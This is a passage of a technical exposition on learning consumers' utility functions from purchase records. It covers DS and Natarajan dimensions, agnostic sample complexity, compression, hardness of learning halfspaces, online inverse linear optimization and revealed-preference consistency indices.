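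Brukhim and colleagues proved that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. They also used a construction from topology to build a class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension, so a finite Natarajan dimension does not guarantee that a class is learnable.

### The optimal rate

The best agnostic rate depends on both dimensions. In November 2025, Cohen and colleagues determined it up to logarithmic factors, except that one term contained the number of examples needed to reach a fixed error in the realizable case. The known bounds placed that number between DS and DS^1.5. Pabbaraju settled it in 2026 by proving a conjecture that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had made in 2014. The number is of order DS, so the optimal agnostic sample complexity, up to logarithmic factors, is

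DS/ε + (Nat + log(1/δ))/ε².

Cohen and colleagues' algorithm has two stages, one for each term. It first uses about DS/ε examples to build a short list of candidate answers for every situation. It then uses about (Nat + log(1/δ))/ε² more examples to learn which candidate to predict. Because the list is short, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the total number of options.

The menu must include the right answer in nearly all the situations where the best function in the class is correct. Including it equally often, but in other situations, is not enough. Suppose a shopper buys coffee a third of the time and otherwise picks one of 100 teas at random, and each function in the class predicts one fixed product. The best function predicts coffee and is right a third of the time. A menu of the 100 teas includes the purchased product two thirds of the time, but a rule that picks from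 this menu is right less than 1% of the time.

For a class with a Natarajan dimension of 10 and a DS dimension of 1,000, the first term is larger when ε is above 0.01 and the second is larger when ε is below it, ignoring logarithms and δ.

For linear demand, the two dimensions are too close for this to matter. As explained earlier, if we set aside each of n consistent purchases in turn and learn from the others with the shortest-vector scheme, the learned rule is wrong about the missing purchase in at most d cases. Brukhim and colleagues show that on a pseudo-cube with n situations, every method of predicting the missing answer has some pattern on which it is wrong in at least n/2 situations. So n/2 is at most d, and the DS dimension of linear demand is between d − 1 and 2d.

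The first term is then never larger than the order of the second, and linear demand needs on the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

purchases, up to logarithmic factors. The compression argument already achieves this.

Learning Leontief demand takes fewer observed purchases. One purchase reveals the proportions in which a shopper buys the goods, so two types of shopper who buy the same bundle in one situation buy the same bundle in all of them. Both dimensions are therefore 1, and the number of purchases needed does not grow with the number of goods.

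### Classes that do not compress well

Some learnable classes have no fixed-size scheme like the one for linear demand. Pabbaraju's 2026 paper gives a scheme for any learnable class that keeps on the order of DS·log m out of m examples, a slight improvement on the boosting scheme described earlier. It also shows that some classes need this many.

*Multiclass Learnability Does Not Imply Sample Compression* (Pabbaraju, 2023) had already presented a learnable class with DS dimension 1 and no compression scheme of fixed size. The construction starts from a family of yes-or-no functions that are undefined for some inputs and that other researchers had shown to be hard to compress. It fills the gaps in each function with an answer that no other function uses. Any example with one of these added answers reveals the whole function, so the DS dimension stays at 1. But the original yes-or-no records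 are as hard to compress as before.

This cannot happen for ordinary yes-or-no classes, since Moran and Yehudayoff showed that every learnable one has a compression scheme of fixed size. David and colleagues extend the result to any class with uniform convergence, meaning that sample error is close to true error for all functions in the class at once. The scheme's size may be exponential in the number of examples that uniform convergence requires.

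### Is compression necessary?

Uniform convergence also makes learning simpler. If it holds, a function that makes the fewest mistakes on the observed choices is nearly the best in the class, so the learner can stop after empirical risk minimization (ERM), the first step of the agnostic conversion, and skip compression.

An example from Daniely and colleagues, translated here into shopping, shows how ERM can fail when the number of possible answers is unlimited. Each type of shopper has a set A of price lists. The shopper buys a hamper labelled with the whole of A when the price list is in A, and otherwise buys nothing. One hamper identifies the type. If the record contains no hampers, a sensible learner predicts that the shopper never buys one. In the realizable case, this learner needs only ln(1/δ)/ε observed choices.

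Another learner could assume that A contains every price list it has not yet seen. The resulting function also fits the record perfectly, so ERM can return it, but if the shopper never buys hampers, it is wrong on every new list. With infinitely many price lists, no amount of data guarantees that this learner succeeds.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz make the example harder by requiring every A to contain half the price lists. This excludes the function that never predicts a hamper from the class. A learner that must choose a function from the class has to work out almost all of A, so every version of ERM needs far more data than a learner that can simply predict "nothing".

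The graph dimension measures this danger. It is the largest number of situations that can each be assigned a reference bundle so that functions in the class produce every pattern of agreement and disagreement with those bundles. With "nothing" as the reference, the hamper class can produce every pattern on any finite set of price lists, so its graph dimension is infinite, although its Natarajan dimension is 1. Daniely and colleagues show that when the graph dimension G is finite, every version of ERM succeeds with on the order of (G + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

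### Counting inequalities for linear demand

With a general linear class, checking a prediction may require comparing the chosen option with every other option. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz prove that some versions of ERM then need more observations, by a factor that depends on the number of options. For linear demand this factor is small, even though there are exponentially many admissible bundles, because a few comparisons between goods are enough to check a prediction.

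The optimality conditions in Balcan and colleagues show when a linear utility function predicts a purchase of some whole goods and at most one partial good, ignoring ties. If there is a partial good, each whole good must offer more utility per unit of money than the partial good, and the partial good must offer more than each omitted good. With d goods, this requires d − 1 comparisons. If there is no partial good, every whole good must offer more utility per unit of money than every omitted good. With f whole goods, this requires f(d − f) comparisons, which is at most d²/4. Each comparison, such as a₂/p₂ > a₁/p₁, is a linear inequality in the weights.

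Now fix n reference purchases. Together they give at most nd²/4 inequalities, and each has a flat boundary in the space of weights. Only the proportions of the weights matter, so this space has d − 1 dimensions. By a standard result in geometry, N flat boundaries divide it into at most (eN/(d − 1))^(d−1) regions. All the functions in one region agree with the same reference purchases. To produce all 2ⁿ patterns of agreement, the class therefore needs

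2ⁿ ≤ (e·n·d²/(4(d − 1)))^(d−1).

The left side grows exponentially in n and the right side only as a power of n, so n is at most of order d log d. For ten goods, the graph dimension is at most 83. There are at most 5,120 admissible bundles in this case, and a general inequality that uses only that number would give a bound of about 520.

Uniform convergence therefore holds for linear demand, without any need for compression. After on the order of (d log d + log(1/δ))/ε² purchases, any function that makes the fewest mistakes on them is close to the best in the class. The same reasoning covers CES demand with a known ρ below 1 and positive weights, because each purchase then imposes at most d − 1 conditions, all linear in the logarithms of the weights. For Leontief demand, the graph dimension is 1.

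Compression still gives much better explicit guarantees. Daniely and colleagues state a bound for ERM that depends on how many different sequences of predictions the learner could make on 2m price lists. For linear demand with ten goods, comparing every pair of goods on every list gives at most about (27m)⁹ sequences. With ε and δ both 0.05, their bound requires about 2.1 million purchases, compared with 26,500 for compression. Most of this gap comes from the constants in the two proofs, so it does not show that ERM needs that much data.

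## Computing a good fit and counting lost utility

The sample sizes so far don't measure computing time. The hard-margin SVM is fast when a buyer with linear utility never lapses, but a single lapse can leave it with no solution.

### One contradictory purchase

The SVM needs weights w under which every recorded purchase scores at least 1 more than every alternative. Suppose a buyer of coffee and tea has a budget of 1. The buyer takes tea when coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, but later takes coffee when coffee costs 4 and tea still costs 1. The difference vectors are (−0.5, 1) and (0.25, −1), and the product of w with each must be at least 1. Adding the two conditions gives −0.25w₁ ≥ 2, so the weight on coffee is at most −8. But the coffee purchase must also score at least 1 more than the inadmissible bundles, which score zero. This requires 0.25w₁ ≥ 1, so the weight on coffee must also be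 at least 4, and no weights satisfy both conditions.

More purchases cannot fix this, because each one only adds constraints. The optimisation routine shows that no solution exists, but it does not identify the lapse. Dropping either purchase would restore a solution here. In a record of 1,000 purchases with 100 lapses, there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose which 100 to drop.

### Trying every small subset

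The agnostic conversion of David and colleagues starts from h*, the function with the fewest errors on the record, and leaves open how to find it. A more direct learner does not need h*. The conversion always ends with a rule that the shortest-vector scheme can rebuild from at most d purchases, where d is the number of goods, so the learner can simply try them all:

1. List every set of at most d recorded purchases.
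2. For each set that some weights fit, rebuild the rule.
3. Count the errors of each rule on the whole record and keep the rule with the fewest.

The list includes the rule that the conversion would have produced, so the rule chosen from the list makes no more errors than h*. The earlier bound on the excess error still applies because it covers every rule that d purchases can produce.

The number of sets makes this computation slow. With 1,000 purchases and five goods, there are about 8 × 10¹² sets. Testing all their rules on all 1,000 purchases takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ predictions, or about three months at a billion predictions per second. With ten goods and the 26,500 purchases that the compression bound requires, there are about 5 × 10³⁷ sets, and no computer could test them all.

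For a fixed number of goods, the running time is polynomial in the length of the record, but the exponent is d. With two goods, the learner can instead count the errors in each interval between neighbouring price ratios, as in the earlier example with six purchases. This takes seconds even for a million purchases.

A similar computational burden arises when a learner answers yes-or-no questions one at a time. The classic agnostic method runs one copy of a realizable learner for every guess about which rounds that learner will get wrong. With T rounds and at most M mistakes, this takes about Tᴹ copies. In *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) discard a copy as soon as its answers form a sequence that no function in the class could produce. Their method checks whether some function fits a given record on the order of T^(V+1) times,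 where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of questions on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. For linear rules, each check is fast because it only tests whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. The exponent still grows with the dimension, as it does for subsets of purchases.

### Why a fast general method is unlikely

Most of the evidence that this is hard to avoid concerns halfspaces. A halfspace is a rule that outputs "yes" when a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold, and "no" otherwise. Halfspaces form a linear class with two options, where "yes" has the features of the situation plus a constant 1, and "no" has only zeros. An efficient agnostic learner for every linear class would therefore also learn halfspaces.

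Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) prove in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that finding a good halfspace can be hard even when a very simple rule fits the examples almost perfectly. The rule is a monomial, which answers yes when several conditions all hold, such as "coffee is discounted and the shopper has a coupon". Even when some monomial gets 99% of the examples right, finding a halfspace that gets 51% of them right is NP-hard, although the better of always answering yes and always answering no is correct on at least half. (A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.) The same holds if 99% is replaced by any fixed percentage below 100 and 51% by any fixed percentage above 50.

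Before 2006, researchers had only ruled out coming within a factor of 84/85 of the best halfspace's accuracy. Two groups then independently lowered that factor to just above one half.

These theorems assume that the learner must output a halfspace. For learners that may output any rule, the known hardness results rest on stronger assumptions. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) shows that if a certain type of random logical formula is hard to refute, no efficient learner can guarantee an error within any constant factor of the best-in-class error η. Under that assumption, even guaranteeing an error of at most 10η is intractable.

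Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reaches a similar conclusion from the assumption, used in much of modern cryptography, that some problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions are hard. The construction places examples in thin parallel layers at right angles to a hidden direction, and the correct answer alternates between yes and no from one layer to the next. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the examples from a shapeless cloud of points with answers chosen by coin toss. But a polynomial that changes sign between neighbouring layers gets almost every answer right, and this polynomial is a halfspace if each of its terms counts as a separate feature.

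So with M features, an efficient learner may be unable to do noticeably better than guessing, even when η shrinks towards zero as M grows. The problem is easy when η is at most of order (log M)/M. At that rate, a sample of about M examples has a reasonable chance of containing no exceptions, so the learner can draw new samples until a halfspace fits one perfectly.

Assumptions about the situations help somewhat. If the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a known algorithm reaches error η + ε in time M^(O(1/ε²)), and Tiegel shows that no algorithm can do much better. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends this type of result to halfspaces with no threshold. It shows that, under a related cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time learner can reach an excess error of 1/(log M)^(1/2+c)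 for any c above zero. Some efficient methods do achieve an error within a constant factor of η in this Gaussian setting.

None of these papers covers budgets, and hardness results for linear classes in general need not apply to a special class such as linear demand. Under their assumptions, however, the results do rule out an efficient method that works for every feature map.

### The soft-margin compromise

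In practice, people who fit linear rules to inconsistent data usually use a soft-margin SVM. It gives each purchase t a slack ξₜ, which is the amount by which the purchase may miss its target, and it charges for the total:

minimise ½|w|² + C·Σₜ ξₜ subject to w·z ≥ 1 − ξₜ for every difference vector z of purchase t, with ξₜ ≥ 0.

The constant C sets how heavily the objective penalizes slack relative to the length of the weight vector. A solution always exists, since zero weights with a slack of 1 on every purchase satisfy all the constraints. The problem is also convex, so any local minimum is global and standard methods find it. For linear demand, the search for the best and second-best bundles works as before.

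In the soft-margin SVM, the total slack is at least the number of mistakes, so a low total means that the rule fits well. This is because when the rule predicts a purchase wrongly, some alternative scores at least as high as the purchase, which makes the slack for that purchase at least 1. If some weights fit the whole record and C is large enough, the soft-margin and hard-margin SVMs give the same solution.

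But a high total slack doesn't show that every rule fits badly, and the rule with the least slack can make far more mistakes than necessary. Consider eleven purchases with a budget of 1 and tea always priced at 1:

- five purchases of coffee at a price of 1.05
- five purchases of tea when coffee costs 1.15
- one purchase of coffee at a price of 4.

A buyer who values coffee 1.1 times as much as tea would make the first ten purchases, so a linear utility function fits every purchase except the last. But the first ten are close calls, and giving each of them a lead of 1 requires weights of at least 24.15 on coffee and 22 on tea. Weights this large also magnify the error on the last purchase, which loses to tea by about 16 and needs a slack of 17.

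If C is large, so that the length of w hardly matters, the soft-margin SVM puts a weight of 1.05 on coffee and zero on tea, for a total slack of only 10.3. This rule always predicts coffee, so it gets all five tea purchases wrong. Because slack grows with the size of an error, one extreme lapse outweighs those five purchases.

Other convex penalties have a similar problem. Huang and Juba cite a 2020 result about methods that replace the count of mistakes with a convex, non-decreasing penalty. Even for halfspaces with Gaussian features, these methods cannot guarantee an error within a fixed multiple of η. As η shrinks, the multiple must grow at least as fast as √log(1/η), up to a constant.

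### Counting lost utility

Slack mixes two things: a required lead of 1, and the amount by which an alternative beats the purchase. Without the required lead, what remains is the suboptimality loss. If X is the set of available options and x is the option the agent chose, the loss of candidate weights w is

ℓ(w) = max over y in X of w·y − w·x.

This is the utility the agent gave up, as measured by w. It is zero if the choice was optimal for w and positive otherwise.

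Suppose the weights are 0.6 on coffee and 0.4 on tea, the budget is 1 and tea costs 1. If coffee costs 1.6 and the agent buys it anyway, the purchase is worth 0.375 and tea would have been worth 0.4, so the loss is 0.025. If coffee costs 4, the purchase is worth 0.15 and the loss is 0.25. The 0-1 error counts one mistake in each case.

The suboptimality loss is convex in w because it is the maximum, over options y, of w·(y − x), which is linear in w for each fixed y. The learner can find the loss's slope from x̂, the best option under the current weights. The loss rises in the direction x̂ − x, so the learner should move the weights the opposite way, lowering them on goods it expected the agent to buy more of and raising them on goods the agent bought instead.

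The weights must have a fixed scale. Otherwise the learner can halve the loss by halving the weights, and zero weights give a loss of zero on every record. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1 prevents this and keeps the problem convex. On the eleven purchases above, the normalised loss is smallest when coffee has 1.15 times the weight of tea. This ratio is at the edge of the range that explains the ten ordinary purchases, so the lapse still affects the fit, but far less than it affected the SVM.

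Normalised weights can still have a low loss without predicting anything. If coffee always costs 2 and tea 1, weights of 2/3 on coffee and 1/3 on tea give every bundle that uses up the budget the same utility, so the loss is zero whichever of these bundles the shopper buys. Prices must vary for the learner to rule out such weights.

### Why a new loss needs a new proof

Realizable learnability implies agnostic learnability for 0-1 error, but not for a three-valued loss that David and colleagues construct. Restated for a shop, their example has the learner predict a set of at most K products from an enormous catalogue, and the outcome is also a set of products. The loss is 0 if the two sets are identical, 1/2 if they overlap but differ, and 1 if they share no products. Each function in the class always predicts one fixed set.

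In the realizable case, one observation reveals the set. Suppose instead that the shopper buys a single product each time, chosen at random from K favourites. Predicting the full list of favourites always gives an overlap, so its loss is 1/2. The catalogue is so large that a learner has almost no chance of naming favourites it hasn't seen. If it has seen 40 of 100 favourites, its expected loss is about 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. To come within 1/4 of the best loss, it has to see about half the favourites.

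David and colleagues show that every method of inferring the missing products from some regularity in those the learner has seen fails for some list. Their proof uses Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees orderly patterns inside any large enough structure. They then combine examples with larger and larger K into a single class. For this class, a fixed number of observations is still enough in the realizable case, but no number is enough in the agnostic case.

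Exact compression also fails for some ordinary losses. When predicting a single number under squared error, the best prediction for a record is its average. No scheme that keeps at most half the numbers can always reproduce that average, but the average of about 1/ε suitably chosen numbers from the record has a squared error within ε of the best. David and colleagues prove that such approximate compression is equivalent to learnability for any bounded loss. The learner must then find an approximate scheme for the agnostic case directly, because a scheme for exact fits no longer provides one. For the suboptimality loss, convexity allows a different approach that also gives a fast algorithm.

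### Learning from one choice at a time

Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues study a learner that updates its weights after every choice in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025). There are T rounds and n features, which for a linear buyer are the amounts of the n goods. In each round, the learner uses its current weights ŵₜ to recommend an option x̂ₜ from the available set, then sees the agent's choice xₜ. The available sets can be almost anything and need not come from a probability distribution, so prices may trend or even respond to the learner.

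Let w* be any weights in the allowed set. The regret is the total utility, judged by w*, by which the agent's choices beat the recommendations:

R = Σₜ w*·(xₜ − x̂ₜ).

The agent's own lapses also have a price. Write Δ for the total suboptimality loss of the choices under w*, which is zero if w* explains every one of them. The regret is then at most of order

n ln T + √(Δ·n ln T).

The bound holds for every w* in the allowed set, and the algorithm does not use w* or Δ. The guarantee is agnostic because it does not require the agent to have a utility function. Δ plays the same role here that η plays for 0-1 error.

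The algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. Find the best option x̂ₜ under the current weights.
2. Observe xₜ and compute the difference gₜ = x̂ₜ − xₜ.
3. Move the weights against gₜ, taking smaller steps in directions where earlier differences have already provided a lot of information.
4. If the weights have left the allowed set, move them back to a nearby point inside it.

For a linear buyer, the first step only requires ranking the goods by value for money. The third step is called the online Newton step. Its best step size depends on how often and how badly the agent lapses, which the learner does not know. A method called MetaGrad therefore runs about ln T copies of this step with different step sizes and averages their weights, favouring the copies that have done well. Earlier methods with logarithmic regret had to store constraints from all past rounds, so each round took longer than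 the last.

The logarithm comes from a neat argument. Let rₜ = (ŵₜ − w*)·(x̂ₜ − xₜ), with units chosen so that rₜ is never more than 1 in size. This number is the utility that the recommendation loses under w*, plus the utility that the agent's choice loses under ŵₜ. The second part is never negative, so the sum S of all the rₜ is at least R. MetaGrad guarantees that S is at most of order

√(n ln T · Σₜ rₜ²) + n ln T.

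If the agent's choices are all optimal for w*, each rₜ lies between 0 and 1, so rₜ² ≤ rₜ and the sum of squares is at most S. Then S is at most of order √(S·n ln T) + n ln T, and so at most of order n ln T. When the agent lapses, rₜ can be negative, but not below −ℓₜ(w*), where ℓₜ(w*) is the suboptimality loss in round t. This gives rₜ² ≤ rₜ + 2ℓₜ(w*), and summing over the rounds adds 2Δ to S under the square root.

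Sakaue and colleagues measure regret against what the agent did because, if an agent always picks nothing, its choices don't show what it would have liked, and no learner could recommend well. The recommendations lose R + Δ in utility compared with the best available options.

They also prove that regret of order n is unavoidable. In round t of their example, the options differ only in feature t, and a coin toss decides whether the agent wants more or less of it. Earlier rounds don't help the learner predict the toss, so it loses a fixed amount per round on average over the first n rounds.

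### From a running total to a batch guarantee

If the situations and choices are independent draws from one distribution, as in the earlier sections, the learner can run the algorithm once through the record and output the average of its weights from all steps. Because the loss is convex, the loss of the average is at most the average of the losses. This guarantee doesn't hold for 0-1 error, where the average of two good rules can be a bad one.

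Suppose no single choice in the record loses more than s under w*. The expected suboptimality loss of the averaged weights then exceeds that of w* by at most order

(n ln T)/T + √(s·(n ln T)/T).

Ignoring constants, the two terms are about 0.009 and 0.030 with ten goods, 10,000 purchases and s = 0.1. If the agent never lapses, only the first term remains and the excess falls roughly as 1/T; otherwise it falls roughly as 1/√T. The 0-1 sample complexities of order 1/ε and 1/ε² follow the same pattern, but here the computation is fast in both cases.

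The batch result concerns how well the learned weights explain the agent's choices, and it relies on the normalisation. Sakaue and colleagues allow any closed, bounded and convex set of weights, including a ball around zero, where a learner could meet the batch guarantee by outputting zero weights.

### Results from 2026

Three papers in 2026 removed the dependence on T, each with some drawback. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, proves that the total utility lost relative to the best available option is of order d for d features and any bounded set of options, or of order Δ + d when the agent lapses.

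For an agent that never lapses, the method covers the possible utility functions with finite grids, one for each level of accuracy. An option is acceptable at a grid point if it is nearly optimal under that point's utility function. Each point has a weight, and the learner recommends the option that is acceptable at points with the most total weight. After seeing the agent's choice, the learner deletes the points where that choice is unacceptable and doubles the weight of those where the choice is acceptable but the recommendation is not. The total weight never rises, because the points where the recommendation was acceptable had at least as much weight as those where the agent's choice was. At each level of accuracy, some grid point close to the true utility function survives, and its weight doubles whenever the recommendation loses more utility than that level allows. This can happen only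 a limited number of times, because the point's weight can't exceed the total.

The method can take a lot of computing time, because the number of grid points can grow like T to a power proportional to d. Its recommendations also need not be optimal under any single utility function, so the learner does not get an estimate of the agent's weights.

The method is practical when the unknown taste has one dimension. Dewasurendra used film ratings from ten users to test a version for agents that lapse. For each user, a model fitted to the ratings supplied the "true" tastes, and the learner was told only which film in each menu of ten had the highest actual rating. Over 256 menus, its recommendations lost 3.53 units of utility on average, compared with 14.82 for the users' own top-rated films. This comparison somewhat favours the learner, because the fitted model defines what counts as a loss.

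*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) obtains regret of order d log d when the options have an exchange structure, such as all sets of exactly five items from a list of d. Each choice then reveals comparisons between pairs of items. If the agent could have swapped item i for item j but did not, then i is worth at least as much as j. Budgets with unequal prices generally lack this structure, since giving up one expensive item may pay for two cheap ones.

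If up to C of the choices are arbitrary errors, the regret is at most of order (C + 1)·d log d. The learner treats each revealed comparison as an arrow from the better item to the worse one. A cycle of arrows, the same kind that violates GARP, proves that at least one choice since the last restart was an error, so the learner discards its comparisons and starts again. Oki and Sakaue count every error equally, whereas Δ is the total utility lost.

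*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) studies options made of whole units, such as shopping baskets with a budget. If the agent never errs and always has a unique best option, the online Newton step makes only finitely many mistakes, however long it runs. The bound on the number of mistakes is exponential in d, but the bound on the regret grows only as d², apart from factors that depend on the range of possible amounts. The learner may therefore make very many mistakes, as long as most of them lose almost no utility. Kitaoka leaves agents that sometimes err to future work.

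### Cheap mistakes and costly ones

One agent can have a better guarantee than another for 0-1 error but a worse one for lost utility. In the table, two agents each make a million choices among ten goods, with utilities scaled so that no choice can lose more than 1. For both, w* is the utility function they follow when they don't lapse. The last row gives R + Δ divided by the number of choices, using the bound of Sakaue and colleagues without its constants.

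| | Many cheap mistakes | A few costly mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses | 400,000, each losing 0.001 | 10,000, each losing 1 |
| Best-in-class error η | at most 0.40 | at most 0.01 |
| Total lost utility Δ | 400 | 10,000 |
| Utility lost per recommendation | about 0.0008 | about 0.011 |

For the agent who makes many mistakes that each lose little utility, the 0-1 guarantee allows a rule that gets 40% of choices wrong, or slightly more, and doesn't limit how much utility those errors lose. The bound on lost utility is far more useful here because it ensures that the recommendations are almost as good as the best options.

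For the agent that makes a few mistakes with large utility losses, the 0-1 guarantee gives a rule that is correct on nearly 99% of choices. This guarantee would be the same if each mistake lost ten times as much utility. The bound on lost utility is about 14 times weaker than for the other agent, because each mistake adds its full utility loss to Δ.

A shop deciding what to stock needs to predict exact purchases, so it would want the 0-1 guarantee if it could compute the rule in a reasonable time. A service that recommends products can tolerate a wrong guess between two things the customer likes almost equally, so the fast algorithm is enough.

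## Choosing a utility class and measuring the misfit

The agnostic guarantee is of little use when the utility class fits the choices badly, as the linear class did for the shopper who wants bread and butter in equal amounts. The learner therefore needs a way to choose between classes and a measure of how badly each one fits.

### When a richer class wins

Enlarging the class lowers the best-in-class error η but raises the excess error ε. For example, every linear utility function is also an SPLC function, with equal slopes on all segments of each good. The best SPLC function is therefore wrong no more often than the best linear one. But with ten goods and five segments per good, the learner has to fit 50 weights instead of 10.

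Suppose that η is 0.20 for the linear class and 0.12 for the SPLC class. Ignoring constants and logarithms, take the excess error after m purchases to be √(D/m), where D is the number of weights. The bounds on the total error are then:

| Purchases m | Linear: 0.20 + √(10/m) | SPLC: 0.12 + √(50/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 2,400 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
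| 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The richer class has the better bound only after about 2,400 purchases. In general, the bounds for a small class 1 and a large class 2 cross at

m = ((√D₂ − √D₁)/(η₁ − η₂))².

If the SPLC class lowered η by only 0.04, the crossing point would be four times as far away, at about 9,500 purchases.

The class of all monotone concave utility functions is at the far end of this trade-off, where no finite number of purchases gives a useful ε.

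### Letting held-out choices decide

The learner does not know η for either class, so it cannot calculate the crossing point. It can instead fit a rule from each class and compare the rules on purchases that it set aside:

1. Split the record into m purchases for fitting and n for testing.
2. Fit one rule from each of K classes, using only the first part.
3. Count each rule's mistakes on the second part and keep the rule with the fewest.

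The test purchases play no part in the fitting, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each rule separately. A rule's error rate on the test differs from its true error by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to any of the K rules is at most 2K·e^(−2nt²), which equals δ when

t = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n)).

If it happens to none of them, the chosen rule's true error is at most t above its test error. Its test error is no higher than that of the truly best rule, which is itself at most t above that rule's true error. The learner therefore loses at most 2t by not knowing which rule is best. If class k has best-in-class error ηₖ and excess error εₖ after m purchases, the chosen rule's error is at most

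minₖ (ηₖ + εₖ) + 2t

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The second δ covers a bad fit in the class that attains the minimum.

The number of test purchases needed grows only with the logarithm of K, the number of classes. For δ = 0.05 and 2t = 0.05, comparing two classes takes about 3,500 test purchases, and comparing a thousand takes about 8,500. A learner who does not know where an SPLC buyer's slopes change can therefore fit a separate class for each of a thousand plausible sets of boundaries, instead of dividing every good into many small segments.

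The formula for t is too conservative when the rules mostly agree, because only their disagreements affect the comparison. If two rules disagree in 15% of situations, the difference between their error rates on 3,000 test purchases has a standard deviation of at most 0.007. A true difference of 0.03 would almost always be detectable, even though it is less than 2t, which is 0.054.

The argument also requires fresh test purchases. If the learner designs a new class to avoid its mistakes on one set of test purchases, that set no longer gives a fair estimate of the new rule's error.

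### Three measures of inconsistency

Economists have developed measures of misfit that do not depend on a particular formula for utility. They compare a record of purchases with all increasing utility functions at once. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, describe several of these measures, including the following:

- **Afriat's efficiency index** is the largest number e, up to 1, for which some increasing utility function ranks every purchased bundle at least as high as all bundles that cost no more than e times as much. With an index of 0.95, the shopper may pass over a better bundle, but never one that is more than 5% cheaper.
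- **The Houtman–Maks index** is the largest share of the purchases that a single increasing utility function explains.
- **The money pump index** is the profit that a trader could make from the shopper's inconsistency, as a share of the shopper's spending.

In the earlier example of a GARP violation, a shopper bought two apples and one pear on Monday and one apple and two pears on Tuesday, each time for 5 when the other bundle would have cost 4. Shrinking both budgets to 80% removes the contradiction, so Afriat's index is 0.8. One utility function can explain either purchase but not both, so the Houtman–Maks index is 0.5. A trader with access to both days' prices could buy each bundle for 4 and sell it to the shopper for 5. The profit is 2 on total spending of 10, so the money pump index is 0.2.

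For longer preference cycles, *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) divides the total profit around the cycle by the total spending. A record may contain many cycles, and Chen and colleagues average over those of length two.

Afriat's index can show no inconsistency when the money pump index shows some. Suppose both fruits cost 1 on Monday, while on Tuesday apples cost 1 and pears 2, and the shopper buys the same bundles as before. On Monday the two bundles cost the same. On Tuesday the shopper pays 5 for one apple and two pears when Monday's bundle would have cost 4. This violates GARP, but an arbitrarily small cut to Monday's budget removes that day's comparison between the bundles, so Afriat's index is 1. The money pump index is 1/8, but it would drop abruptly to zero if Monday's pears cost slightly more than the apples, because the cycle would no longer exist.

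Andrews notes both problems and proves that the first occurs with probability zero if an experimenter draws prices independently from continuous distributions, and if each choice spends the whole budget and depends only on the prices and income the person faces at that time.

### The Houtman–Maks index as a sample error

Of these indices, the Houtman–Maks index is most closely connected to 0-1 error. One minus the index is the smallest sample error that any increasing utility function achieves, if we count a purchase that ties for the highest utility as correctly predicted.

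To see this, take any increasing utility function. The purchases it explains form a consistent set, so their share cannot exceed the index, and the function's sample error is at least one minus the index. Conversely, take the largest consistent set of purchases. By Afriat's theorem, some increasing utility function explains all of them, so its only errors are on the remaining purchases. Computing the index therefore amounts to empirical risk minimisation over all increasing utility functions. (Some papers report the share of purchases to remove instead of the share to keep.)

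This is NP-hard, as He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, note, but they give a compact integer program for it. For each pair of purchases i and j, the program uses only whether bundle j would have cost less than bundle i, the same or more at the prices of purchase i. With n purchases, it looks for numbers φᵢ between 0 and 1 such that, for all pairs it keeps,

φⱼ − φᵢ ≤ −1/(n + 1) if bundle j cost less, 0 if it cost the same, and n/(n + 1) if it cost more.

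Around any cycle of purchases, the left-hand sides add up to zero. If the cycle violates GARP, the right-hand sides add up to a negative number, so no suitable φ exists. In any other cycle, either all the costs are equal or at least one term is n/(n + 1), which outweighs up to n − 1 terms of −1/(n + 1). A solver searches for the largest set of purchases for which a suitable φ exists. Afriat's inequalities include a second unknown, λ, for every purchase, but He and Hu show that a consistency test does not need it.

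A low index is strong evidence that prediction will be hard for every increasing utility function. Let g be the increasing function with the lowest true error η. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample error of g on m purchases exceeds η by more than s = √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ. The smallest sample error cannot exceed that of g. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

η ≥ 1 − HM − s,

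where HM is the index. As in the earlier agnostic bound, the inequality has to cover only g, so the size of the class does not matter. With 1,000 purchases and an index of 0.70, for example, η is at least 0.26 with 95% confidence.

No similar bound holds in the other direction. An index of 1 means only that some increasing utility function fits the whole record. Such a function may still predict the next purchase badly, as Afriat's construction can.

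### Random shoppers who look consistent

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, show how easily a perfect fit can arise by chance. They calculate the probability that a shopper who picks at random from all the possible ways to spend each budget will satisfy GARP. In their example with two budgets, this probability is 82% with two goods and 95% with three. For a fixed number of purchases, and under mild conditions on prices, it approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows.

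A GARP violation requires a cycle, and every cycle has a step where the shopper could afford a later bundle in the cycle even though prices, relative to the budget, were higher on average than when that bundle was bought. This is possible only if the bundle consists largely of goods that happened to be cheap at that step. Random spending over many goods is usually spread too thinly to produce such a bundle, so it rarely violates GARP.

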